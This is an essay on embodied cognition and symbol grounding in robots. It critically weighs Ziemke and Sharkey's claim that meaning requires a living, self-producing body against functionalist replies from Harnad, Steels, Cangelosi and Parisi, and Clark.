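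A bacterium that takes in nothing it can use eventually falls apart, so nobody has to define failure for it. A living system selects what it needs from its surroundings, absorbs it, and gets rid of what it no longer needs. Thure von Uexküll described this exchange in terms of signs, which the system interprets correctly if it succeeds in absorbing what it needed. Ziemke and Sharkey point out that a robot absorbs nothing in this sense. Even the electric "tortoises" that Grey Walter built around 1950, which returned to their hutch when their batteries ran low, took in only current and did not rebuild themselves with it.

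An organism consists of processes that will stop unless it keeps finding and using the right materials. Its actions can therefore go well or badly for the organism itself, and its cues matter because they guide those actions. A robot's metal and plastic stay in one piece whether or not it turns at the right moment. A bad collision might break the robot, but its ordinary successes don't keep it in existence.

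Uexküll and Maturana disagreed about purpose, so each supplies only part of this argument. Ziemke and Sharkey consider the two theories "sufficiently compatible" for comparing organisms with robots, and take self-production from Maturana and the life-task from Uexküll. They don't explain why a system that produces itself should have a point of view from which things go well or badly. Someone who shares Maturana's suspicion of purposes could therefore accept everything they say about cells and still deny that sugar means anything to a bacterium.

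Ziemke and Sharkey also argue that a robot's body isn't integrated in the way a living one is. The parts of an animal's body constantly exchange signals. Signals from muscles and joints let the brain maintain an inner counterpart of the body, which Thure von Uexküll and his colleagues considered the centre of the world as the animal experiences it. According to Ziemke and Sharkey, a robot's controller receives sensor readings from some parts and drives others, such as the wheels, but the parts otherwise interact only mechanically.

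This difference seems to be one of degree. Brooks's robot Herbert already had modules in its arm that monitored its wheels, and an engineer can put sensors in every joint. Ziemke and Sharkey could reply that such signals go to a controller, whereas an animal's cells also respond to each other directly. That is true of the robots they discuss, but it doesn't explain why signals between cells should be necessary for meaning. A bacterium has only one cell, and on their account things matter to it too.

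Their remaining reason is that people assemble robots from parts, whereas an organism grows from a cell. Even robots whose bodies evolved inside a computer are assembled, because someone still has to build the winning design. An organism is a working whole that keeps itself alive from the single cell onwards, and so are its cells, while a half-built robot is a collection of parts. The order of construction matters in their argument because they think it determines whether a system can be autonomous at all. It would be strange for meaning to depend on that order alone.

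### Can anyone put autonomy into a machine?

By 2001 robots could already learn and evolve, and it was natural to expect that more of the same would eventually make them autonomous. Ziemke and Sharkey argue that it can't. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. An organism is autonomous from the start, because it begins as a living cell.
2. Growth and learning preserve this autonomy but don't create it.
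3. A robot consists of mechanical parts and a program, and has no such autonomy to begin with.
4. Training a robot, or letting it organise itself, gives it at most an artificial version of growth and learning.
5. Therefore training and self-organisation can't make the robot autonomous.

They state as a general principle that "autonomy cannot from the outside be 'put' into a system" that doesn't already contain it, and they say this follows from what they have shown about organisms. But they have shown only that organisms inherit their autonomy from earlier cells. It doesn't follow that a system can't acquire autonomy in another way, so they are assuming that what is true of organisms is true of everything else.

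Taken literally, the principle can't be right, because the first living cells arose from matter that did not produce and maintain itself. Ziemke and Sharkey could reply that nobody put autonomy into those cells from outside, since it arose from the way their components interacted. This is a reasonable answer, but it changes the principle, which now requires only that autonomy arise from a system's own processes and so allows people to set up the conditions for it.

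Suppose chemists make a cell in a laboratory. They buy or synthesise the fats, proteins and genes and assemble them according to a plan, for purposes of their own, so the cell's construction is as centripetal as a watch's. The finished cell takes in food, replaces its molecules and maintains its membrane. It is therefore autopoietic by Maturana and Varela's definition, which depends on what a system does, regardless of who assembled it. This cell could not be autonomous on the literal reading of the principle, but it could on the milder reading, because the chemists supplied the ingredients and the cell now keeps itself going.

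Ziemke (2002), in *On the epigenesis of meaning in robots and organisms*, takes the milder view. He recommends trying to create artificial autopoietic systems, which he calls "a more natural route towards artificial minds" than building a body and hoping that its software will develop a mind. This advice would make no sense if nothing people made could ever be autonomous. The laboratory cell also shows that the argument from life is separate from the argument from history. The cell meets the first argument's requirement because it is alive, but it doesn't meet the second's because no history of mutual shaping connects its body to its surroundings.

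Ziemke and Sharkey could criticise the robots of 2001 without the general principle, because adjusting the connections in a control network does not make the body around it produce or repair itself. A Khepera robot that has learned to treat objects differently inside and outside a circle still cannot replace its own worn wheel. This more modest claim is hard to dispute, but it supports a conclusion about meaning only for readers who already agree that first-hand meaning depends on a system's maintaining itself.

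### Clever Hans and two kinds of embodiment

Sharkey and Ziemke had been warning about over-interpretation since at least 1998, when *A Consideration of the Biological and Psychological Foundations of Autonomous Robotics* cautioned against "wishful attributions" to robots. In another paper from 2001, they compared such attributions with the case of Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic. *Mechanistic and Phenomenal Embodiment* (2007), a blog post that summarises the 2001 paper, retells the story. Shown a sum, Hans tapped out the answer with a hoof, and scientists proposed serious theories about how a horse could calculate. It turned out that Hans was responding to slight cues that onlookers gave when he reached the right number. When the onlookers couldn't see the sum, he tapped an arbitrary number of times.

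Sharkey and Ziemke imagine a robot, AutoHans, that always moves forward, turns towards light and turns away from obstacles. An onlooker might say that it likes light and doesn't want to hurt itself. They hold that liking and hurting are in the onlooker's description, just as the horse Clever Hans's arithmetic was. They call this mistake the "clever AutoHans error". In the *Semiotica* paper they say the same applies whenever a robot learns a task its designer has defined. The robot may come to fit its surroundings, but the observer decides what counts as fitting.

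The comparison is useful as a warning, but it has limits. Hans stopped getting sums right when the onlookers didn't know the answer. AutoHans would go on avoiding walls in an empty building, because it depends on people for its goal and design but not for its moment-to-moment success. Hans also had something at stake. The onlookers' cues didn't mean "seven" to him, but they probably meant that he would get a reward if he stopped. The story therefore shows only that correct behaviour is poor evidence for a particular meaning. Sharkey and Ziemke still need their argument about life to show that AutoHans has no first-hand meaning at all.

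In the same paper they distinguish two kinds of embodiment. Mechanistic embodiment is the idea that cognition is embodied in the control system of a machine that senses and acts. It goes back to Loeb's work on forced movement and Charles Sherrington's work on reflexes. Walter's tortoises are a good example. Phenomenal embodiment is the idea that cognition is part of the life of a living body with a subjective world. It comes from Uexküll's concept of the Umwelt. *Mechanistic and Phenomenal Embodiment* describes the two as opposite ends of a continuum.

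For each kind of embodiment, Sharkey and Ziemke ask whether a robot could have it in a strong sense, so that the robot would really have a mind, or only in a weak sense, as a model of something that has one. They adapt this contrast from Searle's distinction between strong and weak AI. Robots clearly have control systems that sense and act, but Sharkey and Ziemke deny that this gives robots minds, because the robots' goals come from researchers. They also deny that robots have strong phenomenal embodiment, because robots don't have living bodies. Robots can still have both kinds in the weak sense. A researcher can treat a robot as if it were autopoietic and learn something about animals from it, as Lund, Webb and Hallam did with their cricket robot.

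The robot among the boxes has sensors that pick out some features of the room and ignore others, and it has functional circles in which those features guide its movements. If "Umwelt" means no more than this, the robot can be said to have one. Winfried Nöth, writing in the same issue of *Semiotica*, lists several reasons for saying so, including that robots, like organisms, sense only part of their surroundings and process stimuli selectively. For Uexküll, however, an Umwelt belongs to a subject, and on Ziemke and Sharkey's account the robot is not one.

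### How strong the conclusion is

The *Semiotica* paper concludes that robots' lack of autonomy makes the idea of first-hand meaning "in today's robotic systems highly questionable". In *Are Robots Embodied?*, Ziemke says more firmly that robots built with current technology cannot themselves be minds. But he is less firm there about the attempt to make robots autonomous through self-organisation. The *Semiotica* paper describes it as doomed to fail, while *Are Robots Embodied?* says only that it "seems to be doomed to fail".

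Ziemke is most explicit in the 2002 paper, where he asks whether his arguments show that artificial minds are impossible and answers, "Of course it does not." He says that robots won't develop meaning of their own "as long as" they are allopoietic machines made of dead hardware and computer programs. This claim is stronger than "highly questionable", but it is conditional. Nöth included no such condition when he wrote that a machine can never have its ultimate goal within itself.

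Jordan Zlatev, by contrast, saw no good reason to think that only living things can have meaning. He argued that a robot with a human-like body, upbringing and social life might have it too. Ziemke takes this possibility seriously. He imagines a childlike robot that learns the names of the family, the dog and the things in the house, picks up new words from the neighbours' children without its owner's knowledge, and perhaps goes to school. He admits that it might then seem counterintuitive to deny that the robot's words mean anything to it.

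Ziemke still denies that the robot has an Umwelt, for two reasons. He thinks Searle's argument still applies because the robot still runs on computer programs. Its body also differs so much from a human one that it would be unlikely to have a human-like Umwelt. The second reason doesn't rule out an Umwelt, because an Umwelt can be quite unlike ours, as the tick's is. His case therefore depends mostly on Searle's argument and on the claim that meaning requires a system that maintains itself.

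Ziemke and Sharkey's argument supports about as much as "highly questionable." They show convincingly that the robots of their time didn't produce themselves and that designers set the robots' tasks. They make it plausible, but don't prove, that this matters for meaning. They end by noting that researchers were working to reduce the designer's role and had begun to let bodies and control systems develop together. Ziemke thought it very unlikely that an artificial autopoietic system, if this work ever produced one, would even remotely resemble a human being.

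## Which bodies and which situations count

By about 2000 many researchers regarded embodiment as essential to any intelligence, natural or artificial, but they disagreed about what it takes to be embodied. In 2001 Ziemke distinguished five notions of embodiment, and two years later he added a sixth. The argument from history and the argument from life each rest on one of these notions. A robot easily satisfies some of the others, so an engineer can truthfully call a robot embodied without contradicting Ziemke's claims about meaning.

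### A rock in the wind

The broadest notion is structural coupling in the loose sense, in which an agent and its environment merely have to affect each other. Stan Franklin, for instance, held that a program with no physical body could be intelligent if it was an autonomous agent coupled to its environment in this way. Quick, Dautenhahn and colleagues, in *On Bots and Bacteria* (1999), turned the idea into a formal definition. A system *X* is embodied in an environment *E* if two conditions hold at every time when both exist:

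- some of the states that *E* could be in would perturb *X*, that is, change its state;
- some of the states that *X* could be in would perturb *E*.

Ziemke illustrates the definition with an example he credits to Quick and his co-authors, a granite outcrop on the Antarctic tundra. Here *X* is the outcrop and *E* is the tundra with its air. The wind acts on the rock, which meets the first condition, and the rock alters the flow of the wind, which meets the second. Because the definition requires only that these effects be possible, the outcrop counts as embodied even on a calm day, though few cognitive scientists would call this a case of embodied cognition.

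The definition keeps only part of Maturana and Varela's idea. It does not require the outcrop to have come to fit the tundra over time, and the outcrop does not continually produce itself.

Quick and colleagues wanted to compare bodies in the physical world with programs in a computer network, so they kept their definition broad and specified no particular material. Their example was Phenomorph, a program modelled on the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. The bacterium alternates between swimming smoothly ("running") and tumbling into a random new direction. It tumbles less when it meets more of a chemical that attracts it, so it tends to drift towards food. Phenomorph moved between web pages by following links, and it responded to keywords chosen by the user instead of a chemical. The more keywords a page contained, the more likely the program was to "run" rather than "tumble". When Quick and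 colleagues described it, Phenomorph could not yet find its way towards pages rich in keywords.

They also acknowledged that being embodied doesn't ensure that anything interesting happens between a system and its environment. They proposed measuring degrees of embodiment, for example by how much can pass between the two and how complex their interaction is. This would probably put the outcrop far below the bacterium. It is less clear that it would measure anything to do with cognition, since a shoreline in a storm also interacts a great deal with the sea.

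### Riegler's repair

Riegler (2002), in *When is a cognitive system embodied?*, objected that every system is coupled to its environment in some sense. Even a word processor is, if keystrokes count as perturbations. His own definition requires a system to have competence in the environment where it developed. This excludes the outcrop, because a rock has no competence.

Ziemke's own wording excludes a rock outcrop less clearly. He requires a history of mutual shaping "between agent and environment" during which the body took form. An outcrop has a similar history, since wind wears it down, its new shape redirects the wind, and the redirected wind wears it differently. Only the word "agent" excludes the outcrop, and he doesn't explain in the definition what an agent is.

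Riegler holds that a system is always embodied in a particular domain. The horse Clever Hans, for example, was embodied in the physical world but not in the world of arithmetic. Riegler considered human-designed systems, including the programs of the time, merely "embedded" in their surroundings.

Riegler used a classification by the mathematician Warren Weaver to explain the problem with designing cognitive systems. A watch has few parts, and they interact weakly enough for a watchmaker to specify each one in advance. A gas has too many molecules for that, but one can describe their average behaviour. An organism has many parts that affect one another strongly, so neither method works. Riegler concluded that nobody could in practice design such a cognitive system, and that it would have to develop. He thought people who wanted useful work from it would have to tame it, as their ancestors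 tamed wild animals.

Riegler's argument is about the limits of designers, and it fits his definition a little awkwardly. If development matters only because it is the one practical way to reach competence, then an exact copy of a competent system should be as good as the original. But the definition excludes the copy because it did not develop in its environment. Riegler also needs a standard of competence. An organism that copes badly dies, but a person usually decides what counts as coping for a program.

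### Bodies, shapes and living things

Some researchers required a physical body. Rolf Pfeifer and Christian Scheier wrote that intelligence can't exist only as an abstract algorithm and needs "a physical instantiation". Physical embodiment in this sense excludes software agents only if the computer they run on doesn't count as their body, and it includes the outcrop again, along with chairs and tables. It is also unclear who would disagree with the requirement, since even the firmest believers in mind as computation accept that a program has to run on something physical, as Ziemke points out in *Embodied AI as Science* (2004).

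Brooks's demand for sensors and motors is stricter. Ziemke considered making this a separate notion but decided against it because he found it hard to say how sensors and motors differ from other channels through which a system and its surroundings affect each other. Oren Etzioni had already replied to Brooks, in *Intelligence without Robots* (1993), that operating systems and databases are real environments too, and cheaper to experiment in. Riegler agreed that these are real environments but added that a software agent had the same problem as Brooks's robots, because someone had designed both. Like Etzioni, Beaulieu and Kriegman (2023), in *Glamour muscles*, saw no difference in principle between choosing actions in physical space and choosing them in a more abstract space such as language.

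Ziemke's next notion, "organismoid" embodiment, requires a body at least somewhat like an organism's in its shape or in how it senses and moves. The robot with microphones spaced like a cricket's ears resembles an organism in that one detail. Cog, a humanoid robot that Brooks's group built at MIT, resembled one much more closely. It had a torso, arms and a head with stereo vision, because its builders thought that studying human-level cognition required a human-like machine.

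The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that bodily form matters because a neural network without a body has no up or down and no front or back, and so is unlikely to generalise from examples the way people do. George Lakoff and Mark Johnson argued that people build abstract concepts out of bodily experience. Ziemke observes that if people understand "grasping an idea" through grasping objects, we could hardly expect a robot without a hand to understand the phrase. He adds that this doesn't explain why hands should matter, or which differences between human and other bodies are important.

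Organismic embodiment requires a living body, one that produces and maintains itself. Uexküll, Maturana and Varela, and Ziemke and Sharkey all take this position, which John Stewart summed up as "Cognition = Life". The requirement excludes every robot built so far, though Ziemke mentions self-repairing materials as one way future machines might meet it.

In 2003 Ziemke added the notion of social embodiment, which he took from the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou and colleagues. They were interested in how postures, gestures and facial expressions arise when people interact, and how these affect thought and feeling. For example, people tend to mimic the bodily states they see in others, and their own bodily states influence their moods. This describes what bodies do in social situations, but Ziemke noted that it doesn't specify what kind of body is needed. He left it open whether a robot or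 a program could be socially embodied.

The table applies the six notions to five cases. Ziemke discusses some of these combinations himself, and the definitions settle most of the others.

| Notion | Granite outcrop | Software agent | Wheeled robot | Humanoid robot | Cricket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural coupling (loose sense) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Historical | Not on Riegler's definition | Only if it organised itself | Not the body; perhaps a controller that learned or evolved | Not the body; perhaps a controller that learned | Yes |
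| Physical | Yes, but without sensors or motors | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Organism-like in form | No | No | At most in details, such as the spacing of its "ears" | Yes | Yes |
| Organismic | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Social | No | Open | Open | Open | Open; Barsalou's work is about people |

The notions of embodiment are not successive levels, each requiring the one before. A program that organised itself would be historically but not physically embodied, whereas most robots are physically but not historically embodied.

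Only the last row, if any, clearly separates a cricket from a person, and Ziemke admits that this is a weakness. Organismic embodiment is the most restrictive of the first five notions, but it applies to every living thing. He writes that it more or less equates cognition with life and so "simply dodges the question" of what makes the cognition of humans and higher animals particularly interesting. He also admits that he has not argued why a human body should allow a different kind of cognition from other living bodies.

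This matters more for a theory of human thought than for the question about robots. If first-hand meaning requires life, Cog lacks it, whatever else distinguishes people from bacteria. But many readers will find it odd that a bacterium meets a condition for meaning that a talking humanoid fails. An account of what people have beyond life might make that easier to accept.

### Being situated among other people

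A society to grow up in is one candidate for what people have beyond life. Brooks's concept of situatedness leaves this out, because it concerned only a robot's physical surroundings. In *New Approaches to Robotics* (1991), Brooks explained the concept with two machines. An airline reservation system is situated because it answers thousands of requests a second and its answers vary as its database changes, but it isn't embodied because it only sends and receives messages. A paint-spraying robot in a factory is embodied because it has to correct for the pull of gravity on its arm, but it isn't situated because it doesn't perceive the shape of the object it paints and repeats the same programmed movements each time. Quick and colleagues would have to call the reservation system embodied as well, since the requests change its state and its replies change things outside it.

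In *Social Situatedness*, Lindblom and Ziemke used a broader sense of "situatedness", in which an agent also learns about and through a social world. They based their discussion on the work of Lev Vygotsky, a Russian psychologist who wrote in the 1920s and early 1930s. Vygotsky held that every higher mental function "appears twice" in a child's development, first between people and later within the child.

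His example was pointing. A small child reaches for something too far away, and an adult takes the outstretched hand as a request and fetches the object. At first only the adult treats the movement as a gesture. After this has happened many times, the child also learns what the movement means and begins to direct it at the adult instead of the object, so that reaching becomes pointing.

The example complicates the contrast between first-hand meaning and meaning that others read into a system, because the adult's interpretation helps to produce the child's own meaning. If that can happen with children, people reading meaning into a robot's movements doesn't show that the robot will never mean anything by them.

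Vygotsky thought that only humans could develop in this way. Lindblom and Ziemke cite Kanzi, a bonobo, as evidence against him. Researchers were trying to teach Kanzi's mother to communicate with word symbols, and Kanzi was there only because he was too young to be away from her. He picked up the symbols without being trained and soon surpassed her. He learned to use about 240 of them, and some researchers compared his understanding of language to that of a two-and-a-half-year-old child. Some apes raised among people, including Kanzi, also point, although there is no scientific evidence that wild chimpanzees do.

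If an ape raised by humans can learn human ways, perhaps a robot can too. The builders of Cog and of Infanoid, a similar Japanese robot, hoped that their machines would develop through contact with human caregivers. Cog had already learned to point, but it did so by practising alone, over many trials, until it could match positions in its camera image to positions of its arm. It pointed at whatever was in the middle of its view, and people's responses had played no part in its learning. Infanoid could find a person's eyes and follow their gaze to a toy, helped by a built-in preference for red that made the toy easier to find.

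Lindblom and Ziemke grant that someone could implement such behaviours without tricks, so their case against the robots doesn't depend on the tricks. They argue that the robots may have the right social surroundings but lack the biology that those surroundings act on. "Admittedly, we do not know exactly which those are," they write of the missing biological factors. They suggest that the missing factor might be self-production, and report that Zlatev, who had defended the possibility of meaning in robots, agreed.

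Kanzi gives this suggestion only weak support. He is alive, but he also has hands, eyes and a brain much like ours, and his success doesn't show which of these made the difference. A cricket is also alive, but its body and brain are very different, and it would learn no symbols from the same upbringing. So being alive is not enough to internalise a culture, and the argument that it is necessary has to rest on something other than the study of apes.

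A more recent paper on machine consciousness, *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), similarly treats self-maintenance, the coupling of sensing with movement, and social coupling as separate things to look for in an AI system. For social coupling, the system would have to go beyond exchanging messages and take part in joint action and mutual attention, as the child and the adult do when one points and the other looks.

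### Robot bodies and theories of mind

In his 2004 paper, Ziemke turned from the question of what embodiment is to what researchers in embodied AI were doing. The paper grew out of a workshop at Dagstuhl in Germany, where one speaker argued that even mathematical thinking is embodied because it builds on bodily experience. Right after that, another participant said that an air traffic controller's work is situated but not embodied, presumably because the controller hardly moves. The two claims contradict each other, but none of the experts present reacted until long afterwards.

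The cognitive scientist Rafael Núñez had already supplied terms for the disagreement. *Trivial embodiment* is the view that minds depend on brains and bodies, which few cognitive scientists deny. *Material embodiment* adds that an account of sensing and moving must consider how a body deals with a real environment in real time. *Full embodiment* holds that the body shapes all human thought, including abstract concepts such as those of mathematics. The speaker on mathematics was defending full embodiment, which the remark about the air traffic controller contradicted.

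Ziemke argued that researchers in the field were confusing a physical model of cognition with a model of embodied cognition. Shakey, a robot built at the Stanford Research Institute around 1970, shows the difference. It moved about in specially prepared rooms containing large painted blocks. A separate computer turned its camera images into statements in formal logic, and a planning program used them to work out what the robot should do. Shakey had a body, but its builders treated thinking as the manipulation of symbols. Raymond Reiter's group in Toronto was still building robots in this tradition in 2004, and few people in embodied AI would have considered its work part of their field.

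By contrast, a group at Berkeley around Lakoff, Jerome Feldman and Lokendra Shastri built computer models of how concepts arise from bodily experience, and saw no need for robots. Defining embodied AI by its use of robots would include Reiter's group but not the Berkeley group. If the criterion is instead a theory of full embodiment, the Berkeley group belongs and many people who build robots don't. Requiring both would exclude much of the work already called embodied AI.

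Many researchers had come to hold, often implicitly, something close to robotic functionalism, the view that the right internal processing and the right causal contact through sensors and motors are enough for meaning. On this view, the robot's body connects its representations to the world, and thinking can still be computation. Ziemke found this hard to reconcile with the field's habit of rejecting traditional ideas about representation. He openly preferred full embodiment, but in this paper he complained that researchers were failing to choose between the two positions.

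He also questioned whether a robot is always a better scientific model than a simulation. Researchers in Zurich went to the Tunisian desert, where desert ants live, to test a robot that navigates like one, and Webb could play real cricket song to her robots. A physical robot has an obvious advantage in these cases because it faces the same problem as the animal. But the robots Vogt used to study the spread of words were no more like people than a simulation is, and their surroundings were no more like human surroundings. Simulations also make it easier to repeat an experiment many times or to let a robot's body evolve.

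The case for full embodiment doesn't by itself support Ziemke's conclusion about meaning. If human concepts depend on human bodies, a robot with wheels may be unable to share them, but it could still have concepts of its own. To deny that, Ziemke has to return to the argument from life.

Researchers still use "embodiment" in several senses. Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, define an embodied system as a "physical, biological, or simulated system" that is autonomous and exchanges signals with its environment through sensors and actuators. They say that its body and controller should be "co-designed or jointly evolved", which treats design and evolution as interchangeable, although the argument from history distinguishes them. Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, find that mainstream AI still mostly treats perception as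 a stage before action, as Shakey's builders did.

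## The functionalist reply: the right capacities and contact with the world are enough

A functionalist defines a mental state by its causes, its effects on other states and the behaviour it leads to. On this view, anything with the right organisation could have a belief about horses, whether it is made of nerve cells or silicon. Robotic functionalism adds that some of the causes and effects must run through sensors and motors. Its supporters can accept most of Ziemke's facts, including that robots come from designers and don't grow or rebuild themselves. They deny that this makes any difference to meaning.

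### Harnad's test

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed that a machine should count as intelligent if a judge who exchanged typed messages with it could not reliably tell it from a person. Harnad calls this pen-pal version T2. His own standard, T3, requires a robot to remain indistinguishable from a human in both words and actions. A T3 robot could discuss horses, find one in a field and lead it home.

In May 2000 Harnad used T3 to answer the Southampton students' summaries of *Rethinking Grounding*. He wrote that a system has intrinsic meaning if its symbols can be interpreted without an outside interpreter, as a person's thoughts can. To meet this condition, a system needs only autonomy and T3 capacity. Harnad meant less by autonomy than Ziemke does. The robot must perform without anyone controlling it and without replaying a prepared sequence. It must also be able to learn, because people can.

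Harnad called the designer's role a "red herring". He even thought that people should be the designers, because otherwise they would end up with a copy of a human that they understood as little as they understand themselves.

He also saw no use for degrees of grounding. A device whose only two symbols mean "I am on" and "I am off" is grounded if each occurs at the right time, but nobody should care. The only degree that interested him was how far a system had progressed from a toy task towards everything a human can do. Regier's network performs a toy task, and a T3 robot might not have a separate part for spatial words. Harnad therefore doubted it was useful to ask whether labelling makes sense to such a fragment. He and Ziemke still nearly agreed about the robots of the time, since Harnad considered any grounding far below T3 trivial.

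James Grady, the student who had defended Ziemke's demand for full grounding, wondered where a robot would get its motivation and what would stop it from being a couch potato. Harnad replied that T3 already covers this, because the robot may be exactly as much of a couch potato as people are. He argued that "T3 is the only filter for relevance", so evolution, brain-like parts and the arrangement of the robot's insides matter if they help a robot pass T3 and are otherwise arbitrary.

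This makes it hard to keep inventing new requirements whenever a machine meets the old ones. But T3 is at most a sufficient condition for meaning, because no tick or cricket could pass it. Harnad acknowledged that other mammals have capacities of their own, but he thought the test was decisive only at the human level, because people are good at reading each other's minds but not those of other mammals. T3 therefore has little bearing on the animals on which Ziemke and Sharkey based their argument.

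### Is meaning like flying?

Grady suggested that evolution was the most natural way to create intelligent beings. Harnad answered that it was also the natural way to create flying ones. But engineers built aeroplanes without repeating the evolution of birds.

The analogy works well against the argument from history, because whether something flies depends on what it is doing now, not on where it came from. Flying doesn't depend on whose purposes it serves, either. An airliner really flies, even though it gains nothing from crossing the Atlantic.

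Other things that animals do, such as feeding, take more than the right movements. Suppose a drone chases a rabbit across a field and pins it down just as a hawk would. The drone is flying, as the hawk is, but it isn't feeding, because the rabbit doesn't help keep the drone running. A robot with the right capacities has meaning if meaning is like flying, but if meaning is more like feeding, a robot could match an animal's behaviour and still lack it. Ziemke and Sharkey's cricket robot is a case of this kind, since it reaches the song without looking for a mate.

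Harnad's account doesn't settle which comparison is right. He explained intrinsic meaning by saying that his thoughts mean what they mean "TO ME", which is very close to first-hand meaning. But he also said that being grounded does not guarantee having a mind, and that the only sure way to know whether a T3 robot has one would be to be that robot. Anyone can see whether a plane is flying, but according to Harnad, nobody outside the robot can see whether its words mean anything to it. The analogy therefore supports his claim that a designed robot can be grounded, but leaves open whether the robot has first-hand meaning, which he thought no experiment could answer.

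### Robots that invent their own words

Luc Steels took the designer's role more seriously than Harnad did. In *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?* (2008), he argued that the robot Shakey could already connect symbols to the world in the early 1970s, since it could obey a command to go to the next room and approach the big pyramid. But its designers had worked out what should count as "big" and as a "pyramid". Steels thought training a robot on labelled examples left much the same problem, because people still choose the examples and take the categories from a human language. He wanted robots to develop the categories and the words for themselves.

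His main example is a guessing game about colours, which goes as follows:

1. Two robots walk up to a table with several colour samples on it. One of them becomes the speaker at random and selects a sample as the topic.
2. The speaker looks for a colour category that includes the topic and excludes every other sample on the table. Each category is a region around a typical colour. If no existing category will do, the speaker creates a new one.
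3. The speaker produces the word it has linked to this category. If it has no word, it strings random syllables together into one, such as "wabado".
4. The hearer looks up the category it has linked to the word, finds the sample that fits and points to it.
5. The game succeeds if the hearer has pointed to the topic. Success strengthens the link between word and category and weakens its competitors, while failure weakens the link. After a failure, the hearer can also use the speaker's feedback to guess what an unfamiliar word means.

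The agents began with no categories or words. In a population of 20 that played the game repeatedly, successful words spread because agents used them more often, until nearly every game succeeded. The agents' colour categories also became more alike, though never identical. When agents only had to tell colours apart, without talking about them, they also succeeded, but their categories varied much more between agents.

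Steels concluded that the symbol grounding problem had been solved. He judged this by the agents' success, which would have stayed at chance level if they had failed to coordinate their words and categories. He limited the claim to words that can be grounded in perception, which excludes words like "serendipity" and the "holy" in "holy water". According to *Solutions and Open Challenges for the Symbol Grounding Problem*, a later review, the step from labels for things to relations between symbols needs the most research. A system needs this step to combine "horse" and "stripes" into "zebra".

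In 2001, Ziemke and Sharkey criticised an earlier version of these games because the robots used words only for labelling. They thought that communication should first of all let agents influence each other's behaviour. The colour game partly meets this objection, because the word determines where the hearer points. But neither robot then does anything with the sample, whereas in Steels's own example of ordinary communication, a diner asks for the wine and gets the bottle.

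This is a problem on Steels's own terms, because he defines the meaningful as what is important in some way, for instance for survival, keeping a job or social relations. His example is a drawing of a British double-decker bus by Monica, a four-year-old. She put the conductor in the middle, probably because buying a ticket was a big event for her, and made the windows larger towards the front, where Steels supposes she liked to sit. The colour game gives the speaker no comparable reason to care about one sample more than another. When the neuroscientist Friedemann Pulvermüller asked what the agents gain by aligning their words, Steels replied that communication would otherwise fail. That explains why the agents need shared words to communicate, but not why they need to communicate at all.

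Steels's agents were also only loosely tied to particular robot bodies. His team often loaded an agent's complete state into a robot before a game and saved it afterwards, so that many agents could share a few robots. For a functionalist this is harmless, because the agent is the organisation that moves from body to body. On Ziemke's account, it shows how far these agents are from natural embodiment.

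### Foragers that need each other's signals

Words have more of a function in the mushroom simulation that Ziemke and Sharkey compared with these games. In *The Emergence of a "Language" in an Evolving Population of Neural Networks*, Cangelosi and Parisi placed each agent on a grid of 400 cells with ten edible and ten poisonous mushrooms. The agent could always tell the direction of the nearest mushroom, but it could see what kind it was only from a neighbouring cell. A second agent, picked at random, saw the mushroom clearly and gave one of eight signals. Eating an edible mushroom added 10 units of energy, and eating a poisonous one subtracted 11. After each generation, the program ranked its 100 agents by energy and made five slightly altered copies of each of the best 20.

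Cangelosi and Parisi compared three populations over 1,000 generations. Agents without signals ended with a little over 150 units on average. Agents that received correct signals from the researchers ended with more than 250, and so did agents that had to evolve their own signals. In one run, most agents came to use one signal for edible mushrooms and another for poisonous ones. In other runs, agents settled on different pairs of signals. A good forager ate 28 edible mushrooms and one poisonous one in its lifetime.

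It is not obvious why the signals became useful, since the agent that gives a signal gains nothing from it. Cangelosi and Parisi found a clue in the population without signals, where the networks still produced outputs that no other agent received. As the agents got better at foraging, these outputs also came to distinguish the two kinds of mushroom. The same middle layer of the network controls both movement and signals, so once it separates food from poison, it needs little further change to produce useful signals. Cangelosi and Parisi compare this layer with Harnad's categorical representations and the signals with his symbols. Harnad later worked with mushroom foragers himself in *The Adaptive Advantage of Symbolic Theft Over Sensorimotor Toil*, where he and Cangelosi made learning categories by trial and error compete with getting them from others through words.

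These signals matter to the foragers' success in a way that "wabado" doesn't to Steels's robots, but they don't affect any individual's survival. Every agent lives for exactly 750 time steps, whatever it eats. If the researchers had swapped the two energy values, the "poisonous" mushrooms would have been the food, without any change to the mushrooms themselves or the agents' initial networks.

### The body as a job that something else could do

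The philosopher Andy Clark has done much to popularise the idea of the embodied mind, but he gives the body a role that a functionalist can accept. In *Pressing the Flesh*, Clark (2008) distinguishes two views that often share a name. One is that the details of the human body help make human experience and thought what they are. The other, which he calls extended functionalism, is that the body is one part of a larger mechanism that also includes the brain and things outside the skin. On this view, the mind depends on how the whole mechanism works, and different parts could do the same jobs.

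Clark uses an experiment by Dana Ballard and colleagues to illustrate such a mechanism. People copied a pattern of coloured blocks on a computer screen while a device tracked their eyes. They looked at the pattern surprisingly often, both before and after picking up a block. When the researchers secretly changed a block's colour, people mostly failed to notice, even if they had looked at it many times. They seemed to take in only the colour or only the position at each glance, and to look again when they needed the other. The eye movements served a function that a larger memory could have served.

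He then imagines three accountants. Ada adds up long columns of figures quickly by jotting intermediate results on paper and glancing back at them. Adder is a snake-like creature that does the same by wriggling on a touch screen and feeling the symbols that appear. Odder does in its head some of the steps that the other two do on paper or screen. If all three go through the same steps, Clark sees no reason to say they differ as accountants.

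Clark makes an exception for experiences of space, direction and being present somewhere. It is hard to imagine hearing a sound as coming from the left while having no idea how to turn towards it. But he thinks even these experiences don't require a human-shaped body, so long as a creature is disposed to act in the right ways.

Clark proposes to define the body, for cognitive science, as whatever does certain jobs. It is where willed action first affects the world, where sensing and acting meet, and what lets a thinker use paper and other outside aids. In people, the same body also digests food and keeps itself alive, but Clark regards this as a contingent fact. For example, someone operating a distant robot can feel present where its cameras are, while the organs that keep the operator alive are elsewhere.

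Ziemke could accept nearly everything in these examples. The distant robot has a living operator, so the case shows that the living part of a system can be away from where the sensing and acting happen, but not that a system could do without a living part. Clark introduces Ada and Adder as intelligent beings and asks whether they are doing the same thing. His comparison is a good argument against tying a particular kind of thinking to a particular kind of body, but he takes for granted that their symbols already mean something to them, which Ziemke doubts in the case of robots.

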